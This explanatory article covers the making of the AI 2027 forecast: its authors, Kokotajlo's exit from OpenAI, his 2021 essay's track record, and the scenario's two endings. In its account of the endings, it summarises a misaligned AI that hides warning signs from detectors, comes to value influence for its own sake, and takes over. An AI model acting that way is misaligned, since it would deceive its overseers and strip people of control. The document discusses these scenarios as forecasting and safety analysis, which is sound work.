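# How AI 2027 was made: its authors, its forerunner and the AI Futures Project

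## Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI and the founding of the AI Futures Project

AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, a detailed story of one possible future with dates and numbers that anyone can later check. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025, having tried to make it as plausible as they could. The story runs month by month and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research further. By the end of 2027 this loop, called an intelligence explosion, has produced superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Along the way, OpenBrain's researchers find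 signs that their newest system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, development continues and misaligned AI takes over. In the slowdown ending, a pause of some months lets the company align its AI.

### From philosophy to OpenAI

Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, came to AI through philosophy. He earned a bachelor's degree at Notre Dame in 2014 and a master's at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017, with a thesis on how people should form beliefs about their own place in the world. He began doctoral study there, then worked at AI Impacts, which researches when and how advanced AI might arrive, and later at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety nonprofit. In August 2021 he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story whose method AI 2027 reuses.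 OpenAI hired him as a governance researcher in 2022, and according to the AI Futures Project, he worked on scenario planning there.

He quit in April 2024. His stated reason was that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI's own definitions of AGI differ a little from the one above. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article based on an interview with Kokotajlo, gives OpenAI's definition as autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work, which excludes intellectual tasks that nobody pays for.

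Kokotajlo's interview with Goldman gives the fullest account of how he lost confidence in OpenAI. He said his worries began before November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. That "sealed the deal" for Kokotajlo, though he said he could not see what went on behind the scenes, and he regretted not having left sooner. He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle it. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence over what could be published. By his count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest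 AI systems".

Most of this is one former employee's impression of the mood at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, supported part of it when he resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. But Kokotajlo's belief that AGI was close was a minority view among prominent researchers in 2024. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought it was decades away.

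### The exit agreement

What made the resignation news was the paperwork. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units" of a holding company, Aestas Management Company. Holders can sell these units only at sales that OpenAI organises, called tender offers. Units "vest" as an employee earns them, and at most companies vested equity then belongs to the employee whatever happens later. OpenAI's terms were different, as leaked copies of the exit letter and general release that OpenAI (2024) used that year make clear:

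1. An employee who resigned had to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep any vested units. The requirement came from the grant agreements that employees had accepted long before.
2. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue, and this one contained such a promise. It ran from unpaid bonuses to claims over whistleblowing.
3. In paragraph 14 the signer also promised to make no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The paragraph has exceptions for protected labour rights and for legal orders, but none for statements that are true, and no end date.
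4. In paragraph 10 the signer promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family.
5. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could take the equity back from a signer who broke these promises, and could recover its legal fees as well.

So an employee who refused to sign could lose the units at once, and one who signed could lose them later for criticising the company. The secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning any of this. In *OpenAI Fallout*, a long commentary on the leaked documents, Mowshowitz (2024) says that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk. That may be slightly too strong, since Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and legal questions and left at around the same time, also reported having no non-disparagement obligation. Still, signing was the norm, and OpenAI pushed for it. In correspondence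 that Mowshowitz discusses, the company gave leavers seven days to sign instead of 60 and discouraged one of them from consulting a lawyer, although it extended the deadline when people objected.

Kokotajlo did not sign. He explained why in May 2024, in the comments under a post on the forum LessWrong by simeon_c, who had proposed that donors reward him for it. He wrote that he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, that he did not yet know what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, "at least". From his reply to another commenter, it appears that this net worth included the equity, which was therefore worth roughly $85 for every $15 of the family's other wealth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), a short profile in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, values the equity at about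 $2 million.

Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI, though he had avoided any new obligation. Readers of AI 2027 know that its lead author spent two years at OpenAI, but he cannot disclose whatever he learned there in confidence, so they cannot tell how much of it shaped his expectations.

### OpenAI's change of policy

Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, reporting that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging its existence was a breach. Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that he had not known about it and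 should have. He added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made the claim of ignorance harder to accept. According to Business Insider's summary, Vox had obtained the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, which contained several passages giving the company sweeping power over employees' equity. Mowshowitz adds that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed exit papers in the old form as late as 29 April 2024, well after the company said it had noticed the problem. Altman may have signed the incorporation documents without reading those passages, but these were founding documents of the entity that held his employees' equity, and departing employees had been told of the threat in plain words for years.

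OpenAI backed down on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its message to former staff, which said the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause bound both sides. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

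Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, and he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had it. Accounts of him giving up $2 million describe what he expected to lose when he refused. Mowshowitz points out that the company's promise still had a weakness, because OpenAI decided who could take part in tender offers, and units are worth little in practice if their holder can't sell them.

The loss Kokotajlo expected is what matters when judging AI 2027. He acted when he thought the money was gone and before there was a scandal to protect him, which is hard to explain unless he meant what he said about OpenAI. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he can forecast, which has to be judged on his record.

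In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The signatories asked for a "right to warn" the public about dangers without reprisal, for ways to do so anonymously, and for a culture of open criticism inside the companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also noted a possible explanation from the letter itself, that confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from saying more. In an August letter to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate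 the most powerful AI models, Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, said that OpenAI's objections to the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a US 501(c)(3) charity based in Berkeley, California, and first named Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Some published accounts say he founded it in October 2024 and others say 2025, while the group's own pages give no founding date. The earlier date is more believable, because AI 2027 came out at the start of April 2025 with five research papers on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, and a group that began in January could hardly have produced all that in three months. The change of name may explain some of the confusion.

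The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, whom it does not name. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long financed work on the dangers of AI, on which grants to make. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $2,035,000 for the project, the largest sum for any group in that round's table. That included a $500,000 matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, so most of this money probably arrived afterward and paid for later work.

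The circle around the fund is small. Mowshowitz, whose account of the OpenAI documents appears above, was one of its evaluators in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, as an evaluator the year before. These ties are public and don't make a forecast wrong, but they do mean that the group's main funder already shares its worries and has no obvious reason to press it towards calmer conclusions.

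An earlier version of the AI Futures Project's staff page lists five people: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Jonas Vollmer. Vollmer, the chief operating officer, had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo's former employer. The current page lists seven people. It omits Vollmer and adds Lauren Mangla as managing director, Nicole Sanna as chief of staff and Brendan Halstead as a researcher on AI capabilities.

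The four people who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo had rather different backgrounds:

- Eli Lifland is the forecaster of the group. He had worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-created TextAttack, a software tool for building texts that fool language models. He ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where participants put probabilities on future events, and has since slipped to second.
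- Thomas Larsen did AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.
- Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard, with a focus on security and hardware, and had been a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He forecasts the production and use of AI chips.
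- Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and the author of the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Neither staff list includes him, but in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) he counts himself as part of the AI Futures Project.

Going by these biographies, Kokotajlo was the only one of the five who had worked at a company building the most advanced models. Any inside knowledge in the scenario came largely from him or from people the authors consulted.

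Since AI 2027, the group has maintained a numerical forecast, the AI Futures Model, which it revises every few months. It spent most of the year to July 2026 on a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present this scenario as a recommendation, whereas AI 2027 was a prediction. It describes a course they think governments should take and consider plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it by ten years.

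The delay depends on what the six-author plan calls a "verified slowdown". The United States and China would agree to it, and several companies in several countries would then advance slowly and openly. Each would disclose "everything but the model weights", Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, referring to the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check a company's safety work without being able to copy its AI. Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that the aim was to stretch a transition that would otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. Axios pointed to a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China as obstacles. Kokotajlo answered that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

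## "What 2026 Looks Like": the 2021 essay and its accuracy

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests mostly on one essay, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he posted on LessWrong on 6 August. It grew out of an online workshop he ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June. *Vignettes workshop* (2021) invited people to write "vignettes", or plausible future histories with a focus on AI. Participants would read each other's work, pick out whatever seemed implausible ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?") and revise. They didn't need literary talent or even realistic views about the future. In the LessWrong version of the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), Kokotajlo thanks John Salvatier for the idea and the Center on Long-Term Risk, then his employer, for supporting the work. He wrote the first half of the essay at the workshop and the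 second, harder half afterwards.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote the 2023 that seemed most plausible if that history were true, and continued this way through 2026. A story built like this is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If each of the five years had an even chance of being right given the years before it, the whole story would have a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account.

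Kokotajlo wrote the essay forwards because most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point". He also thought that writing out a concrete case can change how plausible it seems, and that serious discussion of AI was too abstract. He quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to describe the world, including its GDP, in every year until the intelligence explosion. Shlegeris could not write a consistent story like this himself unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

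The essay was meant to continue until "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." Kokotajlo posted the first five years to get feedback that would help him write the rest, but he never finished it. In a note added after ChatGPT came out, he said that his unfinished draft had AI taking over in 2027, and that he had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. Introducing *AI 2027* on LessWrong in April 2025, he said he had "chickened out". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), attributes the unfinished story to OpenAI's limits on how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public while he worked there. Both explanations can be true, since he had about a year to finish the story before OpenAI hired him.

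In the same note, Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at the time at about 2029, even though his story was heading for a takeover in 2027. One likely reason is that a story built from the most plausible next step at each point leaves out delays that are individually unlikely but add up. He worried that readers who expected AGI to take more than 20 years had accepted the story without noticing where it was going.

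### The predictions and what happened

In the essay, a "bureaucracy" is a program that calls a language model several times, gives it a different small job each time, and combines the results. In Kokotajlo's example, an assistant told to buy a USB stick hands the task to a "smart buyer" component, which searches and compares prices. Developers now call such programs agent frameworks or scaffolding.

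Many of the verdicts below come from Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview with the magazine Asterisk in which Kokotajlo reviewed the essay.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Giant models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | Partly right. Kokotajlo admits he expected better public models by December 2022 |
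| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Near hit. Costs passed $100 million |
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within a year or so | Right. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models. The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations | Close on the number, disputed on the rest |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
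| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | Hype fades and growth in chatbot use slows | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda grows and splits the internet into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers let models run longer, in bureaucracies, instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | AI matches expert humans at the board game Diplomacy, and game training leads to useful agents | Agents came, by another route |
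| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, and people argue over the confusing results | Right |
| 2025 | AI produces almost no helpful new ideas | Badly out of date by late 2026 |
| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | Right |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins | There is a shortage, but the old one had never ended |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Too low |

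The essay's most impressive predictions concern how language models would develop. In 2021 the best-known model, GPT-3, just continued whatever text a user typed. Kokotajlo told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step was. He reasoned that a model that predicts text well could learn to generate it well, which would make it a chatbot. The chatbot could then write notes to itself before answering, which researchers now call chain of thought, and after that several copies could check each other's work. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

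Some of the other correct predictions took less foresight than they appear to. The writer Gwern had already estimated in 2021 that GPT-3 was earning OpenAI and Microsoft roughly 20 times its training cost, so Kokotajlo had a basis for the revenue prediction. He predicted the growth in model size by extending trends from Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI progress.

He also relied on Cotra for algorithmic progress, which made his estimate too low. He assumed that better methods would cut the computing power needed to train a giant model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, an efficiency gain of about 58% a year. This was faster than Cotra expected, but in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander puts the true rate at 200% a year. At that rate, the five-year reduction would be 243-fold instead of tenfold.

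The essay's largest error was its account of propaganda, which takes up much of the text. Kokotajlo imagined states and political campaigns training models to shift opinion, and technology companies training chatbots to nudge users towards approved views. He also mentioned, in passing, Harris's election in 2024. In his scenario, by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin each controlled a part of the internet, and a "Christian Coalition" had its own email client and payment processor. He later told Collier that he had "basically missed this". In 2021 he saw technology companies openly siding with the left and assumed the trend would continue, but they stopped, and some switched sides. He still has "huge error bars" on how much AI influences opinion, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. That uncertainty is reasonable, but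 it doesn't extend to the partitioned internet, which would be hard to overlook if it existed.

Kokotajlo predicted the wrong date for AI success at Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate and betray one another. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, although its opponents didn't know they were facing an AI. He was also wrong about how developers would build agents. He expected them to train language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead.

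Kokotajlo also accepts that he overestimated how quickly new chip factories would open. When Collier suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how slow the physical world is, Kokotajlo called this a myth and said that he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread through society. This doesn't quite answer Collier's point, because billions of people can start using a chatbot without new construction. The factories were the essay's main prediction about building things.

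As of December 2026, the entry for 2026 holds up well on assistants. AI agents now complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Chips are also scarce. "New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027" (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory-chip capacity. Companions that play video games with their users have not become a major product. Kokotajlo now thinks he should have calculated the costs and revenue, since processing live video is expensive and would bring in little extra money. General models also still play slowly. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's own predictions, Claude Opus 4.7 first finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 and needed about 112,000 steps.

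The essay also has a long passage on "chatbot class consciousness", in which chatbots learn to describe their feelings and desires in whatever way users reward. Kokotajlo says he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about themselves when the story reached that point, which suggests that writing a scenario can raise questions its author might otherwise miss. In October 2023 he reversed the prediction, expecting companies to keep their chatbots quiet on the subject. In 2026 he called the original prediction partly right and partly wrong.

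"What 2026 Looks Like" most underestimated AI's capacity for original work. In the 2025 entry, AI's ideas for safety research are mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage", and nothing in the 2026 entry suggests that AI would soon do important science. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

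### The LessWrong grading

The most systematic check of the essay is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025. The grader took every prediction that seemed meaningful from the entries for 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness runs from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend behind it). The grader then multiplied the two to get a "smartness" score of up to 10.

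| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row corrects the published totals of 19, 8 and 6, which add up to only 33. The last column is calculated from the counts. The grader reports a slightly higher average correctness of 1.43, and an average smartness of 3.37. Arb, the research group that devised the scales, had given Isaac Asimov's predictions 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. The grader points out that this comparison is unfair to Asimov, because his predictions were for 36 years ahead on average.

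The prediction about the largest training run of 2024 shows how the scales work. Kokotajlo predicted 5×10^25 operations. GPT-3 had used about 3×10^23, so he had to foresee growth of more than a hundredfold and then a pause. The grader first compared his figure with a model called V3, at 3.5×10^24, which would have made it 14 times too high, but switched to Grok-2, at 3×10^25, after a commenter suggested it. The research group Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024 was exactly 5×10^25. Measured against either Grok-2 or Epoch AI's estimate, the prediction deserves a 2 for correctness. It then scores 8 points out of 10 if its difficulty was 4 ("above trend, or oddly detailed"), or 6 if its difficulty was 3 ("speculative but on trend").

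The assessment therefore depends a good deal on judgement. The grader also lists the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the essay's most impressive predictions, whereas Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The grading took one person about an hour, mostly using intuition and the occasional quick search. The grader changed several correctness scores after comments from Eli Lifland, who was weeks away from publishing AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, but Lifland did not review every prediction or endorse every score.

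A more basic problem, which the forecasting company FutureSearch raises about AI 2027, is that a story has no fixed list of claims, so nobody can measure what share of its details came true. In the 2021 essay, "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, and so does a figure for training compute.

Still, two patterns in the grading seem likely to hold with a different grader. Accuracy fell as the predictions looked further ahead, from 78% fully right for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader also found the technical claims generally more accurate than those about society, which agrees with Kokotajlo's own list of misses.

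### From the essay to AI 2027

*AI 2027* cites the essay as a reason to take its authors seriously. Its website says the essay got many things wrong but calls it "surprisingly successful" and names four hits: chain of thought, inference scaling (letting models compute for longer before they answer), chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, writing of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. He also says that Kokotajlo wrote the essay two years before ChatGPT existed. The gap was just under 16 months (6 August 2021 to 30 November 2022), which is still early enough for the predictions about chatbots to count.

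A sceptic can object that people listen to Kokotajlo because this forecast turned out well. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and someone was likely to look prescient by 2025. In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who would later hold its errors against him to produce their own equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" if they could. The challenge is fair to critics who have the benefit of hindsight. It also slightly weakens the sceptic's objection, because few people wrote anything so detailed, which makes luck a weaker explanation.

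One reader did post a competing list of predictions for the same years in the comments, after spending half an hour on it. The list correctly predicted that models would pass the multistate bar exam in 2023, but its prediction that they would score only about 40% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems in 2024 was far too low. It is much less detailed than the essay and would not win the challenge, but it suggests that a well-informed person in 2021 could get a fair amount right without much effort.

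Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked Kokotajlo whether he was unusually good at predicting or had been looking at the right things when almost nobody else was. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the essay "seems about right". He added that, in his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions is to notice the right things early and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. This is a sensible explanation of his success, and it implies that his advantage had shrunk by 2025, when far more people were watching the same trends.

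The other difficulty is that AI 2027 attempts a harder forecast. It covers fewer years than the essay but, as Kokotajlo told Collier, more technological change. The essay followed AI from predicting text to generating it, then to chain of thought and agents. AI 2027 adds large organisations of agents, models that never stop learning, new architectures and the intelligence explosion. AI 2027 says its forecast through 2026 rests heavily on extending straight-line trends and is "substantially more grounded" than what follows. Kokotajlo told Thane that it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025.

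Collier, who found parts of AI 2027 implausible, asked Kokotajlo how much the essay's record should persuade readers to believe him. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he answered. He suggested that readers imagine how much like science fiction the essay would have seemed in 2021 and compare that with their reaction to AI 2027. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they were not about to live through an industrial revolution.

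Both have a point, but the essay's record supports some parts of AI 2027 more than others. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo can predict the next few kinds of AI system, and where he was wrong about algorithms and original research, he was too cautious. But the later part of AI 2027 also depends on how Washington and Beijing react and how quickly people can build things, and the 2021 essay did worst on politics and construction.

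## Who wrote AI 2027, and Scott Alexander's part

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay alone. AI 2027 has five authors, and Lifland wrote most of the first draft. In 2026 he described the process in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. Lifland said he worked mostly alone in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and the work continued for another nine months before publication.

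Counting back from April 2025 puts the first draft in about January 2024 and Larsen's arrival in about July 2024. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, so he may have helped with the draft while he still worked there.

Two other accounts give a later start. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten at publication that the project began "last summer", meaning the summer of 2024. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column, Kokotajlo teamed up with Lifland after leaving OpenAI. Alexander probably means when Kokotajlo was free to work on the project and Larsen had joined. Alexander himself arrived only in October 2024 and knew about the earlier months second-hand. But Lifland was recalling dates from about two years earlier, and if he was wrong by three months, the first draft could have come after Kokotajlo's resignation.

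The column also says that Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to AGI might unfold, so some of the scenario's ideas may be older than its first draft.

### Drafts and restarts

The authors kept the method of the 2021 essay, writing one period at a time and asking what would happen next. They started with the period up to mid-2025, continued to an ending, then threw the story away and began again. In the introduction to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, they say they started over "many times", though the website gives the impression that they did so once. Lifland told Filan that many features of his first draft survived.

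Writing several drafts let the authors fix an early month of the scenario when a later month exposed a problem. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. That is easier to accept for the first draft than for the later ones, because by then they all knew how the previous draft had ended.

Lifland pointed out that a story written by always choosing the most likely next event can leave out extraordinary events even when at least one is likely to happen. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%. The authors tried to include enough strange events to avoid this problem, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more. However, each one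 gives critics something improbable to attack.

They also forced themselves to be specific where they had little idea of the answer. The misaligned AI in the story comes to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific goal would have been unlikely too.

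### The race ending and the slowdown ending

The authors wrote the race ending first. Kokotajlo explained where the story forks in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on the day of publication. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of misalignment, such as lie detectors going off, but these could be false alarms. In the race ending, the company applies a shallow patch that makes the warning signs go away. In the slowdown ending, it returns to an older, less capable model that is easier to control, and rebuilds using methods that let researchers follow the AI's reasoning.

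The authors added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told Filan another reason was that a single ending might make the authors seem more confident than they were. The new branch went through several versions. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that it was harder to write because the authors were trying to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". In 2021, Kokotajlo had tried to avoid working towards a chosen ending. The slowdown ending is best read as a guess at how humans would most likely keep control if they did keep it.

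The published slowdown ending works only because two or three months turn out to be enough to solve alignment. At first, the team tried for a while to write an ending that would go well even if alignment took much longer, but none of their attempts seemed realistic to them. In the story, the leading Chinese company is only two months behind OpenBrain, so a long American pause would give China the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Lifland said the failed attempts were valuable because they showed how hard it was to justify the geopolitical assumptions that a long slowdown needs.

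The published slowdown ending depends on luck, and Lifland said all the authors would agree that the people in it cannot be very confident of success. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praises the scenario but considers the race ending its only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The authors would dispute the word "miracles", but they too wrote the race ending as the outcome that seemed most plausible.

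A few people failing to write a convincing long slowdown is weak evidence that none is possible. They later wrote one, in AI 2040, by dropping the requirement that governments behave as the authors expect. Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that the slowdown ending forecasts what governments would do and is partly wishful about alignment, whereas AI 2040 is wishful about governments. In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project gave a 25–50% chance that it would make further endings for AI 2027 a priority. It was especially keen on one with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident AGI would arrive by 2027.

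### Who did what

The table follows Lifland's account to Filan.

| Author | Main work on AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The overall vision and much of the high-level narrative |
| Eli Lifland | The first draft, then all parts of the scenario, and near the end the timelines and takeoff forecasts |
| Thomas Larsen | All parts of the scenario from mid-2024, including much of the late drafting |
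| Romeo Dean | The compute and security forecasts and the matching parts of the story, working part-time |
| Scott Alexander | Rewriting several drafts, including the last |

These divisions were loose. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worked full-time and discussed nearly everything.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also lists substantial contributions from several people outside the byline. Jonas Vollmer gave feedback throughout and helped run the tabletop exercises and build the website. Nikola Jurkovic co-authored the timelines forecast. Lisa Thiergart and David Abecassis contributed ideas early on, and Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of the story. Jason Hausenloy helped with various parts. Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the site, where a panel of statistics changes as the reader scrolls. Kokotajlo told Patel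 that such "gadgets" were part of the reason for publishing the scenario as a website.

### Alexander's part

Alexander's name comes second in the PDF edition, straight after Kokotajlo's, though by Lifland's account he spent substantially less time on the project than any of the other four. There are three descriptions of what he did:

- On the website for *AI 2027*, the other authors say that Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style". They credit him with the fun parts of the story and themselves with the boring ones.
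- Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had volunteered part-time since October, doing some writing and publicity. He said he couldn't take credit for the forecast, or even for "the lion's share of the writing and publicity".
- Lifland told Filan that Alexander "just rewrote a few drafts", the final one among them, and made each much more engaging. He thought Alexander was probably a very large contributor to the scenario's success.

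In all three accounts, the forecast came from Alexander's four co-authors. The accounts differ on who wrote the text, mostly because "writing" can mean either drafting it or rewriting the draft. The other four decided what happens in each month and drafted it, and nobody credits Alexander with the supplements. But if he rewrote the final draft, many of the sentences in the main story are probably his. Lifland's account is the most useful because it is specific about drafts and he was there from the beginning. Alexander had a reason to play down his part, since he wanted readers to pay attention to Kokotajlo.

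Alexander told Patel that the team had asked him to help with the writing, and that he found it hard to refuse someone who had tried to give up millions of dollars to speak freely. When he first read the scenario, it was "a giant, giant spreadsheet". Although he had been thinking about AI for ten or fifteen years, the scenario made his worries much more concrete. He could now see, for example, how an arms race with China would come about.

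Alexander, who did the most to make the story engaging, was also less alarmed than his co-authors. He told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the scenario, and that its pace reflected Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, the lowest on the team, while Kokotajlo put it at 70%. Alexander thought that training might produce well-behaved AI more or less by default, and that AI might help solve alignment before humans lost control of it.

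### What Alexander changed his mind about

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the views he revised while working on the scenario. He came to expect AI hacking to frighten governments before AI bioterrorism did. He reasoned that AI was improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also became more worried about the months before one country reaches superintelligence, when a rival that expects to lose might do something desperate, such as bombing data centres.

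Alexander also changed his mind about who would be able to make AI safe. If everything happens within a year or so, he reasoned, there is no time for legislation or a popular campaign, and the outcome depends on a handful of people inside the leading company. He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-minded staff to quit AI companies, and was tempted to urge such people to join. He warned that he had not checked this idea with experts. It is also in tension with his admiration for Kokotajlo, who had quit an AI company.

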